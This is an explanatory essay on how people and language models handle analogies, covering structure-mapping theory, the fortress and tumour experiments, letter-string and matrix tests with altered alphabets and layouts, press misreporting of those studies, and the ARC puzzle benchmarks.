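# Analogical leaps in AI systems and people, and what they mean for relying on AI decisions

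## What analogical leaps are and how people make them

An analogy is a correspondence between two situations based on shared relations rather than shared appearance. People reason this way all the time. A judge applies an old ruling to new facts, a manager borrows a pricing scheme from another industry, and a physics teacher introduces the atom as a tiny solar system. In Live Science's 2025 article *Scientists discover major differences in how humans and AI 'think'*, the journalist claimed that AI "fundamentally lacks" the human capability to make creative mental connections. The journalist also warned that in law, where people increasingly use AI for research, case analysis and sentencing recommendations, an AI that is poor at analogy might miss how a precedent applies to a slightly different case.

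The study behind the article was much narrower. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested three OpenAI language models (neural networks trained to predict text), GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Live Science named only GPT-4. Lewis and Mitchell left reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, to future work. The journalist also misreported the main finding by writing that AI models lack "zero-shot" learning abilities, which here means the ability to solve a kind of problem without direct training on it. The three models solved many problems that way, but they often lost accuracy when the researchers altered the problems, while people mostly did not.

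A press release from the University of Amsterdam, where Martha Lewis works, extended the warning to education and healthcare. In it, Lewis described the models' reasoning as "less about true abstract understanding and more about pattern matching". Most of the dispute is about that contrast. Abstraction means extracting a rule that still applies when the surface details change, and pattern matching means answering based on similarity to examples seen before. There is also disagreement about how much the two differ, since a general enough pattern is hard to tell from a rule.

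### Shared relations and shared appearance

The standard account of analogy comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner, whose *Structure-Mapping* (1983) works through the comparison between the solar system and the atom. Physicists long ago abandoned the model of electrons orbiting like planets, but the example survives because the correspondence is so clear. The solar system is the source, the familiar situation, and the atom is the target, the new one. On the surface they have almost nothing in common, since the sun is yellow, hot and enormous, and an atomic nucleus is none of these. But they share relational structure, the pattern of relations among the parts. In both, a light body revolves around a heavier one that attracts it.

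Gentner distinguished attributes from relations precisely, by the number of arguments each takes. An attribute applies to one object, as in YELLOW(sun). A relation links two or more, as in REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun). A higher-order relation links other relations, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve. Someone who understands the analogy between the solar system and the atom pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. They carry the relations across, so REVOLVES-AROUND(planet, sun) becomes REVOLVES-AROUND(electron, nucleus), and discard attributes such as YELLOW(sun).

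That still leaves too much. The sun is more massive than a planet and also hotter than a planet, and both of these are relations, yet people carry over only the first. Gentner's explanation is the systematicity principle: people prefer relations that belong to a connected system over isolated ones. Mass belongs to such a system, which for the sun and a planet she wrote as a set of equations:

F = G·m₁·m₂ / R² = m₁·a₁ = m₂·a₂

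Here F is the force between the two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, a₁ and a₂ are their accelerations, R is the distance between them, and G is the gravitational constant. If one term changes, others must change too. For example, if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it. The atom obeys equations of the same form, but the force comes from electric charges instead of gravity. Neither set of equations includes temperature, so the analogy leaves out "hotter than".

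The theory also distinguishes analogy from other kinds of comparison. "A sunflower looks like the sun" matches only appearance. Another star with planets resembles our solar system in both attributes and relations, so that comparison is plain likeness. "The atom is a central force system" keeps the relations but replaces the sun and planets with any two bodies, which Gentner called an abstraction.

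Before working out correspondences, the solver has to find something to compare. Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, give a business example. A drone manufacturer is thinking of charging clients by the flight hour while keeping ownership of the drones and responsibility for maintenance. Rolls-Royce is a closer source than razors and blades, the comparison that probably comes to mind first. Rolls-Royce keeps ownership of its jet engines, earns money by the hour of use, and carries risks that used to fall on the customer. Razors and blades also involve a durable product and recurring revenue, but a razor seller makes its profit on the blades, while maintenance and spare parts are costs for the drone maker.

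Retrieval is calling a possible source to mind, mapping is lining up its parts with the target, and matching is choosing the best of several sources. Matching matters in practice because a manager who thinks only of razors can map them carefully and still get the business model wrong.

### The fortress and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, a classic study of how people make analogical leaps, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a medical puzzle. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way to it, and weaker rays harm neither. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

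Some students had first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but they carry mines that explode only under a large force. The general splits his army into small groups and sends them down different roads so that they all arrive at once. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, and the small groups of soldiers to the weak rays. Gick and Holyoak pointed out that the fit is not perfect, because the mines threaten the army itself, whereas the strong rays threaten the tissue around the tumour.

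Eight percent of students found the solution without any story, compared with 76 percent of those who had the story in front of them and were told to use it. So people can apply a solution from one field to another that looks nothing like it.

In a further experiment, the researchers no longer told every student to use the story. Students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly as a test of recall, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might give them a hint, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who were not told this, 3 solved it, and Gick and Holyoak thought it likely that only one of those three had noticed and used the analogy. Both groups recalled the story about equally well, so most of the students who were not told remembered the story but did not see that it was relevant. When the fortress story was the only one to memorise,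 43 percent solved the problem before any hint and 76 percent had solved it by the end.

Two less famous results from the same paper bear on decisions. A good analogy narrowed the search for solutions. Of the students who had no story, 28 percent suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2 percent of those who had read about the fortress. A poor analogy could mislead. In one experiment students had to invent the general's plan themselves, and 24 of them had him send small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the ray treatment out over time, which fails because the healthy tissue gets the same dose as the tumour.

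These experiments used small groups of students and a single target problem, and other psychologists objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is nothing like ordinary remembering. Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025) describes a study by Trench and Minervino that tried to meet this objection. They asked people to argue a point by analogy, using situations that paralleled scenes from popular films they had already seen. When the situation resembled the film on the surface, 70 percent retrieved and used it, compared with 30 percent when only the structure matched. Specialists get better at retrieving sources by structure as they learn a field. In ordinary life, surface likeness is also a fair guide, since things that look alike often work alike.

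We learn little about matching from any of this. As Puranam and colleagues observe, laboratory studies typically give people a single source, so nobody has to choose between plausible rivals. Even when Gick and Holyoak used three stories, they wrote two of them to be as useless as possible for the tumour problem.

The human standard is well short of perfect transfer. An AI system that misses a distant analogy when nobody points to it has done what most of those 15 students did. A test that supplies both the source and the target skips the step where those students failed. Here, a leap means connecting things that have little surface similarity without being given the connection, so the students who got a hint made a good analogy but not much of a leap.

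### Copycat and the letter strings

Structure-mapping assumes that somebody has already described both situations in terms of objects, attributes and relations. Gentner and her colleagues turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which takes two such descriptions and ranks the possible mappings between them. As part of a larger system, the program helped solve 56 of the 60 problems in a standard test of visual patterns, though people had first divided the images into objects.

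Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the Structure-Mapping Engine leaves out some of the most important work in making analogies. For example, Joe Biden once called himself a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders. To map that onto the Golden Gate Bridge, a program has to represent "bridge" as an object, an attribute or a relation, and if it is a relation, specify how many things it relates. People make these choices flexibly while they look for the analogy, but the Structure-Mapping Engine needs most of them to be made in advance.

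Melanie Mitchell, who also worked on the study behind the news story, had helped build a program on the opposite principle. *The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter, 1984) proposed a miniature world for studying analogies, and the resulting program, Copycat, solved letter puzzles. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Nearly everyone answers ijl. Replacing the last letter with d gives ijd, but few people find that answer satisfying.

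In *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, Mitchell (2001) explains that such simple puzzles are interesting because people adapt the concepts in a rule to fit new letters, which she calls conceptual slippage. Most people given iijjkk answer iijjll, changing "the last letter" to "the last group of letters". Most people given kji answer lji, because the alphabetical order now runs from right to left. The hardest of her examples is xyz, since z has no successor and Copycat's alphabet does not loop round to a. Many people admire the answer wyz, whether or not they think of it themselves. Because xyz is at the end of the alphabet and abc is at the beginning, this answer reverses the rule and moves the first letter back one place.

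Copycat explores many readings of the strings at once, at first almost at random. As some readings begin to look promising, the program spends more effort on them but never quite rules out the others. It builds its description of the strings and its mapping between them at the same time. Hofstadter and Mitchell chose letter strings because they strip a problem down until the analogy is nearly all that remains. This simplicity also made the strings a convenient test for language models decades later.

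### What a changed surface can reveal

Copycat's designers gave it its concepts by hand, whereas a language model gets its concepts from training. In the first stage, pre-training, a neural network predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, and the training procedure adjusts the network's numbers to make the actual continuation more likely. Developers then usually train it further on examples of good answers and on human preferences. For a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its steps and an answer, and the procedure strengthens whatever earned a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one such model on thousands of examples of conversational thinking, then with reinforcement learning, then on selected examples, and finally with reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.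 The rewards for reasoning can come from automatic checks. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a forerunner of that model earned rewards for matching a known answer, writing code that worked, and keeping to a format. Checks like these do not test whether the reasoning would carry over to a different problem. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in AI increasingly come from the stages after pre-training, which is one reason to be careful about applying results from GPT-4 to later models.

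Letter-string puzzles have been in print since the 1980s, so a model may well have seen problems like abc and abd during pre-training. If it answers ijl, it may have extracted the rule or it may be relying on the problem's resemblance to ones it has seen. Lewis and Mitchell therefore used counterfactual variants, which keep the rule but change details that memory would rely on, for instance by inventing a new order for the alphabet. A solver that uses abstraction should do about as well on the variants as on the originals, while one that depends on similarity to its training data should do much worse. A lower score could also mean that the variants are harder, so the researchers gave the same problems to people. A steady score is weaker evidence of abstraction if the variants were familiar too.

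AI models sometimes reach the right answer through a rule the test's designers did not intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave reasoning models puzzles made of coloured grids and asked for the rule as well as the answer. The models received the colours as numbers, which served only as labels. In one puzzle, the rule was to pick out the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the numbers that occurred least often, sorting them, and taking the second smallest. That rule fitted all the worked examples and gave the correct answer, so anyone scoring only the answers would have credited Claude with grasping "middle", which its rule did not involve. In another puzzle, where the task was to remove the top and bottom shapes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size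 and then by colour number. Its rule also fitted every worked example but gave the wrong answer.

A model that gave the right answer for the right reason on every altered puzzle would show only that it can apply a rule to new material. Connecting distant fields is a separate ability, because the solver also has to find the source of the analogy, as the students did when nobody mentioned the fortress. Coming up with a new explanatory premise is a third ability. Charles Darwin drew an analogy between distant fields when he saw that competition among living things resembles economic competition. His idea that such competition could account for the origin of species was a further hypothesis, proposed because it would explain the facts. Philosophers call this abduction.

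An AI system could be strong at one of these and weak at another, and different jobs require different ones. The lawyer in the Live Science warning needs to find the right precedent for a slightly different case and judge whether its rule still applies. She seldom needs a new theory. She could not decide whether to trust AI with the case just by knowing whether it is "creative".

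## Analogy problems with altered alphabets, layouts and wording

Applying a known rule to new material is the easiest of these abilities to test and the one researchers have argued about most. The argument started with *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which compared GPT-3's answers to four kinds of analogy problem with those of undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 matched or beat the average student on most of the problems, although it had not been trained on them directly.

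### GPT-3 and the students

The problems included letter strings like Copycat's, pairs of words (hot is to cold as tall is to short), short stories, and a new puzzle called digit matrices. Digit matrices imitate Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of shapes, but use digits instead of shapes. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. Harder puzzles combine up to three rules or use logic. For example, the last column might contain every digit from the other two.

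Webb and colleagues invented this matrix format for the study, so it could not have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 scored higher than the average of 40 students on every type of matrix, though the best student got every problem right. Problems that were hard for the students also tended to be hard for GPT-3, with a correlation of 0.39 on the matrices and 0.7 on the letter strings.

GPT-3 did worst on story analogies. The task was to read a story and pick which of two others was more analogous to it. Only one of the two shared the first story's causal relations. Students clearly outperformed GPT-3, and when the stories had different characters and settings, GPT-3's choices were not reliably better than guessing. GPT-4 did better in a preliminary test.

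Webb and colleagues also tried the tumour puzzle on GPT-3, with results much like Gick and Holyoak's. On its own, GPT-3 suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. After the fortress story, it proposed the converging rays. When two irrelevant stories were added, it went back to the injection, but it found the converging rays again when told to consider the earlier stories. This was a handful of runs, not a scored experiment. The puzzle has been in print since 1945, but GPT-3 missed the standard answer until it had the story, so it probably was not repeating a memorised answer. The researchers also noted that GPT-3, unlike people, had no lasting memory of particular episodes, so the fortress story could help only while it was in the prompt.

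### The same rule in a scrambled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that letter-string problems appear on some web pages, which Webb and colleagues had acknowledged to the journal's reviewers. When Hodel and West asked ChatGPT for an example of a Copycat problem, it supplied some. They called this evidence circumstantial, because ChatGPT had more training data than GPT-3, and got better evidence by changing the alphabet.

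In the normal alphabet, if abcd changes to abce, then ijkl should change to ijkm, because the last letter moves forward by one. The same kind of problem can be set with the alphabet in a different order.

The first thirteen letters are x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the other thirteen are a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

In one problem that uses the new order, xylk changes to xylw, and the solver has to change tnjr in the same way. Since w comes straight after k in this order, the last letter has moved forward one place. The letter after r is q, so the answer is tnjq. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will say tnjs, and one who takes the rule to be "change the last letter to w" will say tnjw. Hodel and West also used problems in which the last letter moves forward two places, so that xylk changes to xylb and tnjr to tnja.

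With both changes in place, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems on four of the six rules. The 121 students who took the same test did about as well as they had on the ordinary problems. GPT-3 held up on the other two rules, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. For those, every letter of the answer is already in the question, so the solver doesn't need to find any in the altered alphabet.

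Hodel and West pointed out that adults would outscore children on these puzzles, yet nobody would conclude that children cannot reason about new problems. So they used the students only to check that the altered problems were fair. Before they ran that check, the original study's first author had predicted that people would struggle with the altered problems too.

### Lewis and Mitchell's larger test

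Lewis and Mitchell repeated three of the four original tasks and altered each of them. They recruited 263 people online for the letter strings, 301 for the digit matrices and 245 for the stories.

For the letter-string problems, the researchers made alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made entirely of symbols. They also ran "counterfactual comprehension checks", which asked a model which letter comes next, or comes before, in the new alphabet. A model that fails this check has not understood the set-up, so its failure at the analogy would be weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy. GPT-4 passed easily, naming the next letter every time, and the previous letter 97 percent of the time when one of the letters had moved and every time otherwise.

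It still did badly on the analogies. The table shows the average percentage correct across all the alphabets. An "adaptation" is a further difference between the example and the new string, such as doubled letters (iijjkkll) or reversed order (lkji).

| Adaptations needed | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 45.2 |
| One | 35.8 | 27.1 |
| Two | 31.7 | 21.9 |
| Three | 26.0 | 19.5 |

On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across alphabets, while the accuracy of all three GPT models fell, most steeply on the symbols. GPT-3 averaged 48.8 percent and GPT-3.5 averaged 35.0, so the newer models were no improvement. But the human advantage shrank quickly on harder problems, and people showed the flexibility described in news reports only on the simplest ones. When a problem called for even one adaptation, people got barely a third right, and their accuracy,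 too, dropped substantially on the symbol alphabets. On the hardest problems, people and models both did poorly, whatever the alphabet.

People and the GPT models made different kinds of errors. Lewis and Mitchell read samples of wrong answers and found that 39 percent of people's followed a different but legitimate rule, compared with 22 percent of GPT-4's and 6 percent of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the question, which people hardly ever did.

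The claim that GPT-3 beat people also depends on who was tested. Lewis and Mitchell's paid online participants did better than the Los Angeles undergraduates on the simplest original problems, and better than all three models even with the normal alphabet.

#### Moving the blank

The digit matrices gave a cleaner result. Lewis and Mitchell made one set in which the blank could be anywhere in the grid and another in which symbols replaced the digits. For example, if the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 6 and the blank is in the middle of the grid, the answer is 4. Moving the blank doesn't change the rule or, arguably, the difficulty.

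| Percentage correct | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 to locate the missing cell in a simple matrix, it was right for all nine positions, while GPT-3.5 was right for six.

Replacing every digit with a symbol made almost no difference, even though it changes the look of a matrix far more than moving the blank does. So the models were not relying on familiar sequences of digits. A likelier explanation for their difficulty with a moved blank is that filling a blank at the end amounts to continuing the text, which is what pre-training trains models to do. Filling a blank in the middle requires the same rule but does not continue the text. Even then, GPT-4 solved nearly half the problems, and guessing would rarely have worked because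 it had to produce the digits itself instead of choosing from a list. It seems to have extracted the rules in many cases, but its success depended on the layout.

#### Mules, pears and records

One of the 18 story problems is about Julius, a mule who sees some pears on a window sill. He suspects they are rotten and wants to get some to find out, but they are too high for him. In one candidate story, a girl named Cindy suspects some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but she cannot afford them. In the other, Cindy wants the records, cannot afford them, and then decides they are probably boring anyway. Both candidates feature the same girl and the same shop, but only the first has the same causal structure as the mule's story, because Cindy wants the records in order to test her suspicion.

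GPT-4 picked the right story in all 18 problems when that story came first, but in only 13 when it came second. People scored 78 percent in either order. GPT-4's sensitivity to order is a flaw, because the order of two options has no bearing on which is the better analogy. A lawyer who asked such a system which of two precedents fits better could get a different answer by listing them in the opposite order.

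Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the right story often matched the source story sentence by sentence, which might give the answer away. When they rewrote the right answers to remove this resemblance, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86 to 72 percent and people's fell from 78 to 70. GPT-4's drop was larger, but 18 stories were too few to tell whether the difference was more than chance. GPT-4 scored at least as well as people on both versions.

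### What the press made of it

The Live Science article misreported the paraphrasing result, saying that the models "may have also been more likely to paraphrase". Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the stories themselves, and GPT-4 may have been more sensitive to the rewriting. The article also reported that people did well on the letter strings and matrices while AI performance "declined sharply", but it didn't explain that the decline was from the original problems to the altered ones. On the original matrices, both models scored almost ten points higher than people.

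BGR's *This Is The Difference Between How Humans And AI 'Think'* said that people could easily spot a repeated letter and remove it, while AI systems "consistently missed the mark". The example goes back to Lewis, who told Live Science that GPT-4 tends to get such problems wrong. An earlier and smaller version of the study gives that remark some support. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) found that GPT-4's results on this rule differed notably from those reported for GPT-3. But GPT-3 was the exception, with no clear gap between it and people on removing repeated letters, so BGR's claim about "AI systems" does not hold even for the models in the study.

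The University of Amsterdam's own press release on the study was more careful than either article, because it mentioned that both people and models struggled with the more complex problems.

### Is it analogy or counting?

Webb and colleagues explained the letter-string failures differently. They argued that solving a problem in a scrambled alphabet requires converting letters into positions in a list, and that language models are notoriously bad at counting along lists. The altered problems might therefore have measured counting rather than analogical reasoning. In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs.

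The preprint of the reply, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) posted under the same title, includes a full example. In the alphabet above, qahv changes to qahm, and the task is to change kwbf in the same way. Without being told to use code or that positions mattered, GPT-4 wrote code that looked up each letter's position, counting from zero. The letters of qahv were at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, and those of qahm were at 12, 13, 14 and 17. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two places, applied that to f, and correctly answered kwbt.

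When GPT-4 could run code, it did about as well as people on the same problems. Without code, it got 21.7 percent right. As a control, Webb and colleagues told the version that could run code not to use it, and it got 22.5 percent right. Writing out its reasoning without code helped GPT-4 a little, but it still did much worse than people. Webb and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, and it was right 10.8 percent of the time.

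One kind of failure fits their explanation especially well. When asked to extend a sequence at the wider interval, GPT-4 with code got nine out of ten problems wrong. According to Webb and colleagues, in those nine it treated the interval as one without using the code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the interval and answered correctly.

However, matching human performance here did not require high accuracy. The preprint lists 50 errors in 120 problems for GPT-4 with code. The sample was small because the researchers had to read each answer by hand. When GPT-4 declined to answer, they reran the problem until it answered. Because the scrambled alphabet had been online since 2023, they also tested a new one, and GPT-4 did equally well.

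Lewis and Mitchell replied that a solver does not have to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first, only what "next" and "previous" mean in the given alphabet. Hofstadter and Mitchell had deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string problems. By turning letters into numbers, GPT-4 had replaced an unfamiliar problem with a familiar one, in which 5 6 7 8 becomes 5 6 7 9. Lewis and Mitchell also observed that code helped less with sorting and with repairing a faulty sequence, where number patterns are less useful, and that nobody had tried it on the symbol alphabets.

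In response to the point about familiar problems, Webb and colleagues argued that analogy is for solving new problems by turning them into familiar ones. This is a fair answer, since we would probably call it clever if a person had thought of renumbering the letters. The remaining disagreement is about whether the analogy or the computer program should get the credit.

The comprehension checks partly separate the two explanations. GPT-4 could almost always name the next letter in a new alphabet, and at the narrow interval the solver only needs to do that twice, once to spot the rule and once to apply it. Poor counting therefore cannot fully explain the errors there. The counting objection is much stronger at the wider interval, where the solver has to measure a gap, which GPT-4 plainly could not do. The objection does not obviously apply to the digit matrices, where moving the blank requires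 no counting along an alphabet, or to the order of the stories, and the reply included no tests of either.

The models Lewis and Mitchell tested also had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. A model that can find a relation and apply it when asked to do each separately may still fail to do both at once. That would be a limit on working memory as much as on abstraction, and developers of reasoning models set out to remove it.

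### Children, adults and a secret code

Children are a useful comparison because adults recruited online have seen plenty of puzzles. In *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) gave problems with very short letter strings to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. A typical problem was "If ab changes to ac, what should gh change to?" The researchers then used the same rules with the Greek alphabet and with an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols, which they introduced to the children as secret code letters.

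| Percentage correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

In the Latin alphabet, three of the four models did better than the children. All four models did worse with the symbols than with the Latin alphabet, but the children did not. Every model sometimes took a rule literally, by answering gc because the example ended in c, but none of the adults or children did.

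Stevenson and colleagues tested why the models made mistakes. The models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet, which requires no knowledge of its order, but they had trouble going back one place or forward two in the symbol alphabet. When asked only for neighbouring letters or symbols, Claude 3.5 did well and about equally in all three alphabets, yet its analogies still got worse from one alphabet to the next. The researchers concluded that the models could not build a representation of a new alphabet on the spot. Work on smaller open models suggests a similar weakness. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), two such models largely solved "next letter" problems after two examples but did worse on "previous letter" problems, where they went wrong on the letter that had to change.

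There are two reasons not to assume that children would also beat later systems. The researchers limited each answer to ten tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models had no room to work anything out, while the children could stop and think. The models also date from 2024. The University of Amsterdam's *an 8 year old defeats ai* (2025), which publicised the study that December, called them "today's leading AI models" and compared the children's 67 percent on symbols with 34 percent for AI. That 34 percent is an average of quite different scores from four models, none of which was a reasoning model.

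Models of the same generation could differ a good deal in performance. The survey *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a 2024 test in which the letter strings carried meanings taken from words. Claude 3 performed as well as people, but two other models did not.

### The November 2026 retest

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the scrambled-alphabet problems from Webb and colleagues' reply. Each model answered 1,200 problems at each setting, with 100 for each of the six rules at the narrow interval and another 100 for each rule at the wide one.

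| Model (developer) | Interval of one | Interval of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort (OpenAI) | 99.17 | 97.33 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 90.50 | 85.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 80.67 | 76.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 64.33 | 62.67 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu AI) | 58.67 | 29.50 |

GPT-5.4 got 21 of its 1,200 problems wrong, whereas GPT-4 without code had solved only about one in five problems of the same kind. At the narrow interval, GPT-5.4 scored at least 98 percent on every rule, including the removal of repeated letters, which BGR had offered as proof of what AI cannot do. Long and colleagues describe no code tool in their set-up, so the model apparently kept track of the alphabet in its own reasoning. If so, GPT-5.4's score cannot be credited to a computer program, and the claim that language models cannot work with an alphabet they have only just seen does not hold for GPT-5.4.

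How long a model reasons affects its accuracy. At its low effort setting, GPT-5.4 scored 89.33 percent at the narrow interval, ten points less than at high effort. But more time alone does not make a model accurate. GLM-5.3 was the slowest of the five, at 64 seconds per problem against about 11 for GPT-5.4, and also the least accurate.

GLM-5.3's result is evidence against the claim that newer models have fixed the problem. Widening the interval by one letter halved its score, the sort of fragility that Lewis and Mitchell described in GPT-4, and left it below the 51.5 percent that people scored at the wider interval in Webb and colleagues' study. The other four models scored above that figure, but all of them except GPT-5.4 did badly on at least one rule.

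The most common weak point was repairing a faulty sequence. At the wide interval, Kimi-K3 solved 48 percent of these problems, GLM-5.3 solved 7 percent and Qwen3.8-27B solved 3 percent. The scoring may explain some of the errors, because Long and colleagues accepted only the expected answer even when another rule fit the example. Suppose bfghi changes to efghi, and the task is to change hirkl in the same way. The expected answer is hijkl, which puts the sequence in order, but "change the first letter to e" also fits the example and gives eirkl. When Webb and colleagues looked at GPT-4's errors on this type of problem, they judged that 16 out of 20 followed a valid rule other than the intended one.

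The human figure of 51.5 percent also calls for caution. Long and colleagues tested no people and borrowed it as a rough reference. It is also much lower than Hodel and West's results would suggest, since their students handled the same alphabet and interval about as well as ordinary problems. The instructions may explain the difference. Hodel and West gave their students an extra example to introduce the scrambled alphabet, while the example in Webb and colleagues' study did not involve it. GPT-5.4 would be far ahead of most people on either test, but whether a model scoring in the sixties is above or below human level depends on which group of people it is compared with.

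The result has other limits. Every problem used the same scrambled alphabet and a single rule, with none of the added adaptations that neither people nor GPT-4 could handle. Four of the models ran only at their default settings, so the ranking may partly reflect how much computing each provider allows. Problems in this alphabet have also been on a public website since 2023, so models trained later could have seen them. Webb and colleagues ruled that out for GPT-4 by using a new alphabet, but Long and colleagues did not check. Exposure alone seems unlikely to explain the scores, because the other models could have seen the problems too and did much worse, but testing a second alphabet would settle the question with little extra work.

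### Matrices and stories since GPT-4

The retest covers only the letter strings. Unfortunately, no one appears to have tested a 2026 model on the matrices with the blank cell moved, even though that result was the hardest to explain away. Researchers have kept using text matrices, but for other purposes. The benchmark *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) expands the grid to ten columns and replaces definite values with probabilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) describes new matrices made of characters, with the missing cell in the bottom right corner, where GPT-4 did best. In a pilot, nine people got only 44 percent of them right when they had to write the answer themselves.

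For the stories, the results on answer order and paraphrasing come from GPT-4 alone. A reasoning model might compare the two candidate answers more thoroughly and be less influenced by their order, but strong scores on letter strings are not evidence of that. Anyone who plans to rely on a model to choose between precedents or other past cases can test it in minutes by presenting the options in both orders and checking whether the answer changes.

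Results from older models are still being used to describe newer ones. In May 2026, the review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* still cited Lewis and Mitchell for the finding that people do significantly better than any of the language models, which was true of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple letter strings.

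## Puzzle benchmarks with unfamiliar rules

The letter-string tests apply familiar rules, such as "next letter", to unfamiliar material. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), every puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC in 2019 with a paper that proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns a new skill. He proposed this because a program that plays Go very well may only have had a lot of practice at Go.

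The comparison is fair only if solvers don't benefit from knowledge that others lack, so ARC relies on what psychologists call core knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as including the ideas that objects persist and collide, that things can be inside or outside other things, and that some things pursue goals. Each puzzle is unique, so a solver can't have memorised the answer, and has too few examples to learn from by repetition.

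### A puzzle about inside and outside

The grids below follow an example in *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026). Language models usually receive the colours as numbers. Here 0 is black, 2 is red, 3 is green and 4 is yellow.

```
0 0 0 0 2         0 0 0 0 2
0 4 4 4 0         0 4 4 4 0
0 4 2 4 0   -->   0 4 3 4 0
0 4 4 4 0         0 4 4 4 0
2 0 0 0 0         2 0 0 0 0
```

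The red cell inside the yellow frame turns green, and the red cells outside it stay red. But the example also fits other rules, such as "turn green any red cell that shares a side with a yellow one". The solver now has to change this grid in the same way:

```
2 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 4 4 4 4
0 0 4 2 0 4
0 2 4 0 2 4
0 0 4 4 4 4
```

The right answer turns the two red cells inside the frame green and leaves the other two red. The rule about shared sides would also change the red cell that touches the frame from outside. Real puzzles come with several worked examples to rule out alternatives like this, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

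### Three versions, and how people did on them

The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. A puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. Beger and colleagues cite an average human score of 64 percent on a public set that is somewhat easier than the private one.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but needs longer reasoning. A puzzle may apply several rules in sequence, or use symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that all were solvable. Each puzzle took them about five minutes.

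ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets a few controls but no instructions, and has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games and withheld 110 harder ones, half for testing commercial models and half for its annual competition.

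Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. A game qualified if at least two of them finished every level, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

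That figure is low partly because the scoring is strict. If a typical successful human player needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

(h / a)²

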